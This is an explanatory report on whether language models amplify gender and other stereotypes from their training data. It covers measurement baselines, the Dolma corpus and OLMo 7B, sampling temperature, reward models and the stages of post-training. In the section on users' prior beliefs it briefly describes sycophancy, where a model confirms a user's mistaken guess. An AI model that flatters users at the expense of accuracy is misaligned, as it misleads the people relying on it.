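# Do language models amplify human preconceptions, and can control over training data prevent it?

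## What it means for a model to amplify a preconception

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots run on these models, which people use to write, answer questions, get advice and screen job applicants. The models learn from text that reflects the preconceptions of the people who wrote it. A preconception is a belief about a group or a question that someone holds before looking at the particular case. A stereotype is a preconception that links a social group to a trait or a role, such as the belief that nurses are women. A model may reproduce the preconceptions in its training text unchanged, weaken them or strengthen them, and the conclusion depends a good deal on what we compare the model with.

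Developers build a model in stages. They start with a corpus, the body of text from which the model will learn, usually drawn largely from the web. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in the corpus, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. If "he" follows "the engineer said that" more often than "she" does, "he" becomes the more probable continuation without a programmer writing a rule about engineers. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using examples of good answers, preference data (sets of answers with the better one marked) and often reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring system rewards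 some of them.

The later stages of training use much less text than the first. OLMo 7B, for example, learned from 2.46 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) in pretraining and from smaller sets of examples and preferences afterwards. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) traced gender stereotypes from corpus to output in this openly published model. A preconception can grow or shrink at any stage of training. It can also pass from one model to another, because developers now train models partly on synthetic data, which is text that other models produced.

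People had reasons to hope that machines would judge with less prejudice than humans do. Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* recounts a well-known 2004 paper for which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent close to 5,000 résumés, identical except for the names, to 1,300 job advertisements. Applicants with traditionally European American names got interview offers 50% more often than applicants with African American names. A program can apply one rule to every applicant, and many experts thought of artificial intelligence as coldly logical. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the opposing view to the philosopher Langdon Winner, who in the 1970s attacked the idea that technology is a neutral tool. By 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had sorted bias in computer systems into bias that already exists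 in society, bias that arises from technical constraints, and bias that emerges only in use.

For language, evidence against this hope came from word embeddings, which are simpler than today's models. An embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear around it, so words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Differences between vectors capture relations. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the step from "king" to "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined an embedding built from Google News articles and found that the same step led from "computer programmer" to "homemaker". They then generated 150 word pairs related as "she" is to "he" and showed each pair to ten American crowd workers. At least half the raters called 29 of the pairs stereotyped,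 including sewing and carpentry, and nurse and surgeon. The gender lean of occupations in the news embedding closely matched that in an embedding built from a web crawl (a rank correlation of 0.81), though one might have expected professional journalists to produce less stereotyped text than the web at large.

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. The test measures how quickly people pair words, on the theory that they are faster to pair words they already associate. The paper replaced reaction times with distances between word vectors in an embedding built, according to Princeton Engineering, from 840 billion words of web text. Names of flowers were closer to pleasant words than names of insects were. Female names were closer to family words, male names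 to career words, and African American names were closer to unpleasant words than European American names were. The field also took from the test a distinction that matters for chatbots, between explicit bias, which a model states when a user asks it directly, and implicit bias, which shows only in indirect tests or in decisions.

Both studies establish that preconceptions pass from text into machines, but neither measured whether they grow in the process. Bolukbasi and colleagues did argue that embeddings can amplify bias, using a hypothetical search engine looking for a computer science student. It would rank John's page above Mary's, though the pages differed only in the name, and so make women in the field harder to find. This is a plausible effect on the world, but it doesn't show whether the embedding is more skewed than the news articles it was trained on.

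### Amplified relative to what

In this report, a model amplifies a preconception when its output is more skewed than a named baseline. That baseline can be the training corpus, the world, or what the user already believed, and people who say that models "amplify bias" tend to conflate the three.

Whether a model amplifies a skew depends on what its output is compared with. Suppose, using invented figures, that women hold 50% of the posts in some occupation, but make up 40% of the people the corpus mentions in that job and 35% of the characters in a model's stories about it. A user who has not read the stories guesses that 20% of the workers are women. The model's figure is 5 percentage points below the corpus figure, so the model has amplified an existing skew. It is 15 points below the real share, but 10 of those points were already in the corpus, so fixing the training process alone would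 leave most of the error in place. It is also 15 points above the user's guess, so a user who took the stories as evidence and moved to 35% would halve their error.

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) tested how FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, linked pronouns to occupations. They scored the same outputs against several baselines, on a scale where positive numbers mean amplification. The model's choice of pronoun scored 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against pronoun counts in English Wikipedia, which was part of the training data, and −0.125 against US labour-force statistics. Depending on the baseline, one could therefore report that FitBERT amplifies gender bias strongly, slightly or not at all. Wang and Russakovsky warn that the negative score is not reassuring, since the model still favoured "he" overall, and increases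 for some occupations cancelled decreases for others. Because a fill-in-the-blank sentence has no single right answer, the choice of baseline is a judgement about what the model is for.

A model can inherit a distortion it did not create, because its training text may already differ from the world. *Gender bias in machine learning* compares 43,368 texts with official labour statistics and finds such gaps in several kinds of work. Women slightly outnumber men among technicians and associate professionals, but the texts have 1.43 men for every woman. Skilled farming, forestry and fishing employ 3.47 men for every woman, but the texts have 13.8. There was no significant difference for managers. Text does partly reflect actual employment. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* cites a correlation of 0.50 between the gender lean of occupations in a Google News embedding and actual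 employment, which leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known explanation of why a huge corpus would misrepresent the world. It argues that large web corpora over-represent dominant viewpoints, and that size does not fix this. In a University of Washington article, Bender called it a fallacy to suppose that scraping the whole internet brings in diverse views, because not everybody is online, and not everybody who is online feels comfortable taking part. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. The title has drawn most of the attention to whether models understand anything, but the argument about corpora holds either way. That argument does not estimate how much skew pretraining adds or how much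 post-training removes.

Bender and colleagues recommended that developers curate and document their datasets rather than take in everything on the web. This is a form of data governance, the rules and practices for what enters a corpus, who may refuse to have their data included, and what developers record about it. People and sites often refuse through an opt-out, a signal or setting that declines the use of their data for training. Researchers also work on unlearning, a family of methods meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

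The user's prior belief is the baseline that technical work on amplification most often omits, and it is also the least stable. In the invented example, believing the stories would improve a guess of 20% but worsen a guess of 45%. Whether a model corrects people on balance therefore depends on what its users already believe. There is some evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs about political opponents. The outcome also depends on whether the model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model given the 20% guess might simply confirm it.

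Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, argues that comparing people with machines is a red herring because AI reflects the society that made it. On this view, asking which is fairer is like asking whether a person or their reflection is more beautiful. The analogy works well for the corpus as a whole but less well for individual cases. A particular user's belief may be far more or far less prejudiced than the average of the web, and an employer choosing between a recruiter and a program needs to know which treats applicants worse. Xiang also grants that AI is an imperfect mirror, and a measure of amplification tries to capture how imperfect it is.

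### The basic measure and what its sign tracks

The simplest measure uses the corpus as its baseline. For each occupation, take the share of women in the text the model generates, subtract the share of women in the training text, and average the differences:

amplification = (1/n) × Σ (share of women in generated text − share of women in training text)

where the sum runs over all n occupations. In the example above, with a single occupation, the result is 35 − 40 = −5 percentage points. Thaler and colleagues use this measure, and their work shows how easily its sign misleads. They define positive values as amplification of bias and negative values as the reverse. But a positive value only means more women. When OLMo's base model wrote about fewer women than its corpus did, the measure came out negative, and they described the result, sensibly enough, as amplified gender bias.

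A more serious problem than labelling is that the average tracks women's overall share, while a stereotype is a difference between jobs. The table compares three hypothetical models on a care job in which the corpus has 70% women and a repair job in which it has 20%. The last column shows an alternative measure that counts change in the direction each job already leans as positive, whether that means more women in the care job or more men in the repair job.

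| | Women in care job | Women in repair job | Gap | Average change in women's share | Average change along the existing lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 70% | 20% | 50 points | | |
| Even shift towards men | 60% | 10% | 50 points | −10 | 0 |
| Wider gap | 80% | 10% | 70 points | 0 | +10 |
| Narrower gap | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0 | −20 |

The basic measure gives zero for both the model that exaggerates the stereotype and the model that nearly erases it. It detects only the even shift, which makes women scarcer in every job but leaves the contrast between "men's jobs" and "women's jobs" unchanged. The alternative measure detects changes in that contrast but misses the even shift. A reader who sees a single amplification figure therefore needs to know which measure was used.

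The alternative comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao et al., 2017), which made "bias amplification" a standard term. Zhao and colleagues trained a system to label photographs with an activity and the people and things taking part in it. Women were the cooks in about 67% of the training photographs of cooking, but the trained system identified the cook as a woman in 84% of those it labelled. The often-quoted rise from 33% to 68% is in the gap between women's and men's shares; women's own share rose by about 17 points. Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 verbs, the average amplification on the development images was 5 points, and fewer than half of the verbs showed any. Verbs that already leaned at least 70% towards one gender showed more amplification, 7.2 points on average.

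Zhao and colleagues note that a classifier trained only for accuracy on lopsided data can learn to give the majority label every time. If two thirds of cooking photographs show women, "woman" is the best guess for a photograph too blurred to tell, and a classifier that makes that guess for every blurred photograph will produce labels more lopsided than the data. Language models do not have quite the same problem, because they can sample words in proportion to their probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely one. The result for photographs is therefore a reason to look for amplification in text, but only weak evidence of it.

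Even for photographs, part of the measured amplification was a uniform shift toward predicting "man". Wang and Russakovsky re-analysed the second dataset in the 2017 study, which covered objects rather than activities. The system had predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images, when the true figure was 71.2%. Once they adjusted the cut-off so that it predicted men at the correct rate, measured amplification fell from 4 points to 0.1. They also found a case in which the 2017 measure got the direction of the change wrong. Men appeared in 56% of the images with ovens, so the measure counted ovens as a male object, although men made up an even larger share of the dataset as a whole. When the system tied ovens more closely to women, the measure therefore recorded a reduction in bias. Their re-analysis does not cover the cooking figure, which comes from the activities dataset.

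Tokas (2024) adds in *DPA* that some measures that count how often labels occur together fail on balanced data. The 2017 formula skips any job that is split exactly evenly in the corpus, even if the model's predictions for it are heavily skewed. Wang and Russakovsky trained the same image classifiers five times and found that the accuracy ranking held steady, but amplification scores varied too much between runs to rank the models. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

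In text, the baseline itself is hard to measure. Counting which words occur together can misrepresent the skew of a corpus, because writers tend to leave out what they take for granted. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since people mention a nurse's gender mainly when it surprises them, so a simple count would wrongly associate nursing with men. Counting pronouns and family words in the same sentence, as Thaler and colleagues do, should reduce this problem, though their list of gendered terms also includes "male" and "female".

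### Misrepresentation and decisions

A skew can harm people by misrepresenting them or by affecting decisions about them, and the measures above mainly concern misrepresentation. A model misrepresents a group when it associates the group with particular roles or leaves it out. In 2017, for example, Google Translate turned Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". Any harm would come from the effect of many such sentences on readers' expectations. Decisions cause harm when a system gives some people less of something they need or want. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists Amazon's recruiting algorithm, which penalised women, and the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him.

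A system's decisions can do serious harm without amplifying anything. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Wang and Russakovsky compared its predictions for two racial groups and found amplification close to zero at almost every cut-off. But among people who did not reoffend, the share labelled high-risk differed widely between the two groups at all realistic cut-offs. The training labels in such systems typically come from arrest records, so a model that reproduces them faithfully also reproduces any bias they contain. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) makes the general point that an amplification score of zero does not mean a model's predictions are unbiased.

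It is risky to infer either kind of harm from the other. Thaler and colleagues cite research in which measures of bias inside a model correlated poorly with its behaviour on practical tasks. If a model writes too few women engineers into its stories, a separate test is needed to find out whether it also marks down a woman who applies for an engineering job.

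## How pretraining turns skewed text into a skewed model

Some of the distortion in a model is already in its source material. Age distortion is easy to check because official records show how old working women and men are. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, many of them found by searching for social categories such as "doctor" or "neighbour". Women appeared younger than men on every platform. Among celebrities, whose birth dates are public, the gap was 6.5 years on IMDb and 3.3 years on Wikipedia, so errors in guessing ages from faces can't fully explain it.

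The US census shows no systematic age gap between women and men in the workforce. It doesn't break down age by gender for single occupations, so Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of their categories to five broad industries and compared Google's images with the census by industry. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year examined, but the images showed the men as older. The relationship between age and gender in the images correlated only weakly with the one in the census (0.13).

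Seeing such images also shifted people's beliefs. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants who had just found a picture of a woman in an occupation guessed an average age for its workers that was 5.5 years lower than the guess of participants who had found a picture of a man. A control group that saw no such pictures already guessed about two years lower for jobs they thought of as women's. The pictures widened that gap by 0.8 years, amplifying what people already believed.

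The same association appears in language models. For GPT-2 Large, an openly available OpenAI model from 2019, the paper measured whether each of 3,495 social categories was closer to sentences about men or women, and to sentences about old or young people. The two measures correlated at 0.87, so categories closer to men also tended to be closer to old people. Eight other models, ranging from early word embeddings to GPT-4, gave similar results. This is strong evidence of a stereotype but not of amplification, because there is no matching correlation from GPT-2's own training text to compare it with.

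Guilbeault and colleagues tested the association in practice by having ChatGPT (running GPT-4o mini, in June 2024) write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most requests included one of 32 names, half female and half male, matched for popularity, ethnicity and implied age, with 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less experience. Résumés requested without a name fell in between.

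ChatGPT then scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women, by about 0.04 points per year. That is little more than one point over 30 years, but one point can matter when a recruiter reads only the top of a ranking. Young women scored higher than young men, so the pattern is not a uniform penalty for women. The test cannot show where the skew arose, because GPT-4o mini had already gone through post-training and OpenAI does not publish its corpus.

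### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo 7B

Researchers need access to both the corpus and the base model to find out whether pretraining adds to a skew. Thaler and colleagues had both, because the developers of OLMo 7B also released Dolma, its corpus of about three trillion tokens. Their 2024 results concern an early open model far behind current systems, but few studies have traced a stereotype so directly from corpus to model.

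For each of 220 occupations, the study took a sample of 100,000 Dolma documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 leaned female, led by "homemaker" at 85%. Most occupations also had a smaller share of women in the text than in US employment. The study then gave the base model 23 sentence openings per occupation, such as "On a typical day, the engineer", and collected 50 continuations of each opening under each of four sampling settings. This produced about a million texts, or over 3 million including those from the two post-trained versions.

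Their stereotype score measures how far each occupation is from an even split:

score = average over occupations of |share of women − 0.5|

A score of 0 means every occupation is balanced between genders, and 0.5 means every occupation belongs entirely to one gender. Dolma scored 0.25 and the base model 0.35, which correspond roughly to average splits of 75:25 and 85:15.

Most of this rise comes from a general shift towards men. Women's share fell by 8.5 percentage points on average, with drops in 21 of 22 occupational sectors. Nearly nine in ten occupations already leaned male in Dolma, so the same 8.5-point drop in every occupation would account for roughly 6 to 8.5 of the 10 points, depending on how strongly the 28 female-leaning occupations lean female.

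The remainder is sharper stereotyping by occupation, which is much less uniform:

| Sector | Score in Dolma | Score in base model | Change in women's share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 0.21 | 0.35 | −15.7 |
| Installation and repair | 0.27 | 0.40 | −14.1 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 | −12.6 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | −7.3 |
| Personal care and service | 0.08 | 0.02 | −5.6 |
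| Cleaning | 0.02 | 0.04 | +2.7 |
| All occupations | 0.25 | 0.35 | −8.5 |

Farming and cleaning fit the idea that the model exaggerates stereotypes, since the difference between them grew by 18 points. Healthcare practitioners fit it less well. This group, which includes both nurses and surgeons, was close to balanced in Dolma, yet it shifted further towards men than construction did. Construction had little room to shift, because its score implies that women made up only about 13% of the people in the text. In personal care, which leans female, the general shift towards men brought the model closer to balance than its corpus.

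Thaler and colleagues' counting method may have inflated the rise. They counted a phrase like "the nurse and her husband" in Dolma once for each gender, which pulls the corpus figure towards an even split, but they discarded any model-generated text that contained words for both genders. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to the corpus, and the true increase might be smaller than 0.10. The 0.10 figure also describes only the base model, since later training pushed women's share well above its level in the corpus.

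### Why a learner might exaggerate

The training objective itself gives a model no reason to exaggerate. Suppose that 60 of 100 identical passages continue with "he" and 40 with "she". Pretraining penalises the model according to how improbable it made each actual continuation, so if it gives "he" a probability of p, the average penalty is

−0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

The average loss is smallest, at 0.67, when p is exactly 0.6, matching the 60:40 split in the corpus. A model that exaggerated the split to 80:20 would have a higher loss, 0.78. A perfect learner would therefore reproduce the corpus split, so amplification has to come from imperfect learning, from passages unlike anything in the corpus, or from the way software turns probabilities into words.

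People constantly write sentences unlike those in the corpus. When such a sentence contains little evidence about a person, the model has to rely on what usually accompanies its words, and group membership is an easy shortcut. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal account of such shortcuts, which arise when the corpus pairs a task with a wrong answer more often than with the right one. Frequency then favours the wrong answer even though the prompt points to the right one. That framework concerns factual errors, but stereotypes can work the same way. If the corpus mostly pairs surgeons with men, that pairing can outweigh a detail in the prompt showing that this surgeon is a woman.

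An irrelevant detail can change the gender a model assigns to a person. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine models on short scenes containing something stereotypically male or female that had nothing to do with the person described. A female-associated concept raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, mere presence had 73% of the effect of linking the concept to the person directly. The probabilities that base models gave to pronouns moved in the same direction, so the effect exists before any word is sampled. The study shows that models overextend associations, but not that they amplify the overall skew, because it did not compare these shifts with a corpus.

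Exaggeration could also come from the order in which a model learns things. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, divide the total training error L into the error on majority examples and the error on minority examples:

L = L₁ + L₀

At each step, training adjusts the model in the direction that reduces L fastest. If minority examples are rare, L₀ has little influence on that direction, so early training proceeds almost as if the minority were absent. Bachoc and colleagues call the predictor that minimises L₁ alone "stereotypical" and the one that minimises L "representative". They prove that the two are very close when the imbalance is strong. This makes it easy to stop training too soon, because the total error is already low at the stereotypical predictor and further training moves the model away from it only slowly.

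Their simplest example is a model with a single adjustable number, x. The majority error is x²/2, so the majority's best value is 0. The minority error is δ(x − c)²/2, where c is the minority's best value and δ is its small weight. The sum of the two errors is smallest at x = δc/(1 + δ), the best compromise. With δ = 0.01, a step size of 0.01 and a starting point of −2c, training takes about 525 steps to reach the majority's best value. It takes roughly 230 more to cover nine tenths of the tiny remaining distance to the compromise.

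The delay also appears in real networks. Bachoc and colleagues removed 99% of the pictures from one of ten image classes and trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-18. Its accuracy on the rare class stayed near zero for about 60 passes through the data. Reaching 90% accuracy on that class took nearly four times as much training as reaching 90% overall. The ratio was about two and a half for a larger network, and about five on income data in which high-earning women were 3% of the examples. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) finds a similar order of learning. Networks first learn to give the answer that would be best if they ignored the input, which favours the majority.

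Bachoc and colleagues tested only images and tables, so it is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. OLMo 7B made roughly one pass through its corpus, so it could not catch up over dozens of passes. But even a pattern that makes up 1% of such a large corpus occurs an enormous number of times.

A different theory shows that learning can reduce a bias as well as amplify it. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use "bias" to mean a difference in test error between two groups, and compare a model shared by both groups with a separate model for each:

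amplification = error gap with a shared model / error gap with separate models

They worked this out for ridge regression, a kind of linear prediction simple enough to analyse exactly. The ratio could exceed 1, meaning amplification, even when the groups were the same size and the data had no misleading correlations. It could also fall below 1. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on red and green digits after flipping 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green ones. The shared model had a smaller error gap than the separate models because what it learned from the cleaner red digits also helped with the green ones.

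The two theories can both be right about training time, although they seem to conflict. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training so that the minority can catch up. In the calculations of Subramonian and colleagues, longer training generally increased amplification in models with more parameters (adjustable numbers) than examples, and reduced it in models with fewer. But Bachoc and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on the training examples, whereas Subramonian and colleagues measured error on new ones, where shortcuts learned late in training increase error most. OLMo 7B had about 350 training tokens per parameter, so if each token is crudely counted as an example, longer training should reduce its bias. This is weak evidence, because tokens are not independent examples and a language model is far more complicated than ridge regression.

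### How sampling sharpens a split

Even a model that has learned the corpus split exactly can produce more lopsided text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and software then picks one. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the software favours likely words. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

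new probability of word i = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the probability of "he" rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. If the software always picks the most likely word, it picks "he" every time, and every story is about a man.

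| Split the model has learned | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.5 | Always the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | 64:36 | 69:31 | 100:0 |
| 75:25 | 83:17 | 90:10 | 100:0 |
| 90:10 | 96:4 | 99:1 | 100:0 |

Another common setting, top-p, drops the least likely words. With top-p at 0.9, the software keeps only the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. In the two-word case, this leaves a 60:40 split unchanged but turns 92:8 into 100:0.

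But sampling does not explain the amplification in OLMo 7B. Thaler and colleagues found amplification under all four of their settings, including a temperature of 1 with no words dropped, where sampling adds no skew. The sampling setting and the type of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variance in women's share. This does not show that sampling is harmless in general, because the lowest temperature they tried was 0.7, which shifts a 60:40 split by only 4 points, and they never had the software always choose the likeliest word. The variance also includes large differences between occupations, such as homemaker and welder, which make a shift of a few points look small.

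### The case that models mirror their data

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) rejects the common view that models simply reflect their training data, so that cleaner data would solve the problem. Its reason is that studies typically find larger effects in models than in the data or in people. But comparing models with their data is different from comparing them with people, and the common view has better support than this argument suggests.

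The best evidence for this comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which examined more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. It measured bias using pairs of sentences that differ only in a stereotyped word, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall lean. In OLMo 2 1B, a small model from a later generation than OLMo 7B, the score rose most sharply within the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was acquiring basic language skills, and then levelled off.

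Yahia and colleagues also measured how often the words in each pair appear together in the corpus, compared with chance. From step 2,000 of training onwards, the model tended to lean most towards the stereotype on the pairs with the strongest stereotyped associations in the corpus. The same was true of Pythia 1B, which was trained on a different corpus, and for most types of bias. This adds to the evidence from OLMo 7B, which concerns only gender. The scores rose and then stayed level, which gives little support to the idea that language models first overshoot towards the majority and then recover.

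Controlled experiments can show that changing the text changes the model, which a correlation cannot. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small fill-in-the-blank models from scratch on about 100 million words, changing only the corpus. In one version, they added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered term, which made the corpus 59% larger. Bias grew clearly less during training than with the original text. Adding the same number of random duplicate sentences reduced bias only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the gender balance, not the extra text. The result held when they repeated the training with different random starting points. Removing toxic sentences also lowered bias.

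These experiments are strong evidence that stereotypes come mainly from the corpus, but much weaker evidence that the model reproduces them at their original size. Yahia and colleagues compare rankings, which would be the same if the model doubled every skew in its corpus. Trhlik and colleagues show that less skewed text gives a less biased model, which would be true with or without amplification. Neither team ran a direct test, which would train the same model on corpora in which, say, 55%, 65% and 75% of engineers are men, and then count how many of the engineers in its stories are men.

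Yahia and colleagues also found some variation that the corpus cannot explain. They compared ten models trained on identical text with different random seeds, the numbers that determine things like a model's starting values. Overall bias scores differed little, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. They also compared 25 models that differed only in their training data. On one benchmark, a model trained on a mixture of two corpora scored 63.5%, while models trained on either corpus alone scored 61.0% and 61.9%. If models averaged their sources, the mixture should have scored in between. But the difference could be chance, because scores on that benchmark typically varied by nearly a point between random seeds in a smaller model.

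*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) reports a much larger departure from the data. ClinicalBERT is a language model for medical text, and its associations with demographic groups contradicted its training corpus in 65.6% of cases, rising to 80% for Black patients. The audit concludes that the model generated most of this bias itself. But ClinicalBERT was a general-purpose model before it was trained on clinical notes, so associations missing from the notes may come from the earlier text.

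*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) compared the gender that speech translation models gave to particular terms with how often each gender occurred for those terms in the training data. When one model chose a masculine form, that form was usually the more common one in the data (221 of 243 cases for Spanish). But none of the models closely followed the data term by term, and the study concludes that they had absorbed a broader masculine skew. OLMo 7B looks similar, with women's share falling in almost every sector, including some that were close to balanced in the corpus. In both cases, the models seem to have learned that people are usually men more thoroughly than they learned which jobs or words are exceptions.

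## What later training corrects, hides and leaves in place

Most people use language models only as assistants, which developers make from base models through post-training. The stages of post-training reward different things, so they can affect a stereotype differently.

Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first stage of later training. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but now from sample requests paired with good answers. In principle, the model should move towards whatever skew those answers have. If they include many stories about women engineers, it should write more such stories.

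Preference training compares whole answers. Human raters, or another model, look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a separate program that gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model from the marked pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods commonly assume that a rater's choice depends on the difference between two scores, r:

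P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Fully optimising these scores multiplies a model's odds of writing A rather than B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose raters choose a story about a woman over an equally good story about a man 55% of the time. The scores then differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds of a story about a woman rise about 7.4 times. A model that began with an even split would then write about women 88% of the time, compared with the raters' 55%.

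A slight lean toward one gender among raters could become a strong one in the model. But if raters lean equally for every occupation, the odds of that gender appearing rise by the same factor for carpenters and secretaries, and the order of jobs from most male to most female does not change. To weaken the stereotype, raters would have to favour women more in stories about carpenters than in stories about secretaries.

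Some recent models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that software can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. These tasks do not directly reward writing about women or men, so any effect on stereotypes would be a side effect.

### Stereotypes in reward models

Reward models can themselves favour stereotypes. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models by having each score alternative answers and counting the highest-scoring one as its choice. One benchmark, BBQ, asks questions that invite a stereotyped guess, such as who planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene. Without further information, the right answer is "unknown". On such questions, two of the models tended to prefer the stereotyped answer, and two others tended to prefer "unknown".

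A good result on one test did not guarantee a good result on another. UltraRM was among the most accurate models on BBQ, but it preferred stereotypes for every demographic group on StereoSet, which offers a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one. Some other models scored irrelevant sentences as highly as sensible ones, so their lack of a preference for stereotypes doesn't show that they are unbiased. All the models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about certain other groups.

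The choice of reward model alone could therefore lead one developer to strengthen a stereotype and another to weaken it, even if both start from the same base model. Elle did not train language models on these scores, so we don't know how large the effect on a finished assistant would be. Most of the data also date from the third quarter of 2024, and developers have since built newer reward models.

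### OLMo 3 from base model to assistant

To see what each training stage does, researchers need to compare the same model before and after it. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares four versions of OLMo 3 7B, a later model from the developers of OLMo 7B: the base model, and the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after RLVR.

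Each version wrote short stories about fictional workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university education, at four sampling temperatures. The prompt stated the worker's gender for half of the 19,200 stories and asked the model to fill in missing details such as name and gender for the other half. A second model then labelled the worker's gender in each story as male, female or unstated. Its label was correct for 90.5% of the stories in which the gender was known.

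When the prompt didn't specify gender, every post-trained version wrote about women more often than the base model did. The odds of writing about a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. Odds are the share of women divided by the share of men, so the change in percentage points depends on the base model's share of women for each job. The table applies these average ratios to four hypothetical starting shares.

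| Women in base model's stories | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

Jobs that the base model gave almost entirely to men mostly stayed that way after later training. Across all versions of the model, the odds that a carpenter was a woman were 0.006 times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a secretary were 8.21 times those for an artist. The odds were also lower for mechanics (0.016 times) and programmers (0.14 times), and higher for nurses (7.40 times). Doctors, scientists and gardeners did not differ significantly from artists.

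These ratios come from a regression that gives each occupation a single value for all four versions, so they cannot by themselves show that the gap between jobs survived training. Separate plots for each version provide better evidence. In them, the male-dominated occupations remain the least likely to have women at every stage. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that post-training raised the number of women across occupations but the base model's stereotypes persisted.

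Most of the rise came with fine-tuning. The later increases are small compared with the uncertainty (the 95% interval is 1.72 to 3.11 for fine-tuning and 1.65 to 4.65 for DPO). Some of the 2.31-fold rise at fine-tuning may come from a change in the prompt's wording. The base model received a first-person description ending in the opening words of a story, while the later versions received a direct request. The later versions all used the same prompt, so this problem does not affect comparisons among them.

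Mentioning a university education in the prompt doubled the odds of getting a woman, and a higher sampling temperature lowered them. The temperature effect fits how sampling works, since a low temperature makes women more frequent wherever they are already more likely.

### What the fine-tuning text does not explain

A developer hoping to control stereotypes through data would look for the cause of this shift in the fine-tuning examples. Gadhia and colleagues did this with the roughly 2.1 million pairs of requests and answers used to fine-tune OLMo 3. They counted about 2.41 million female words, such as "she" and "aunt", and 2.24 million male ones, or 7.7% more female words. If the model had simply absorbed this ratio, the odds of a woman would have risen by a factor of about 1.08, far less than the observed 2.31. The examples also mostly associate the occupations with men, so someone who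 had only these counts would have expected little change, or even a shift towards men.

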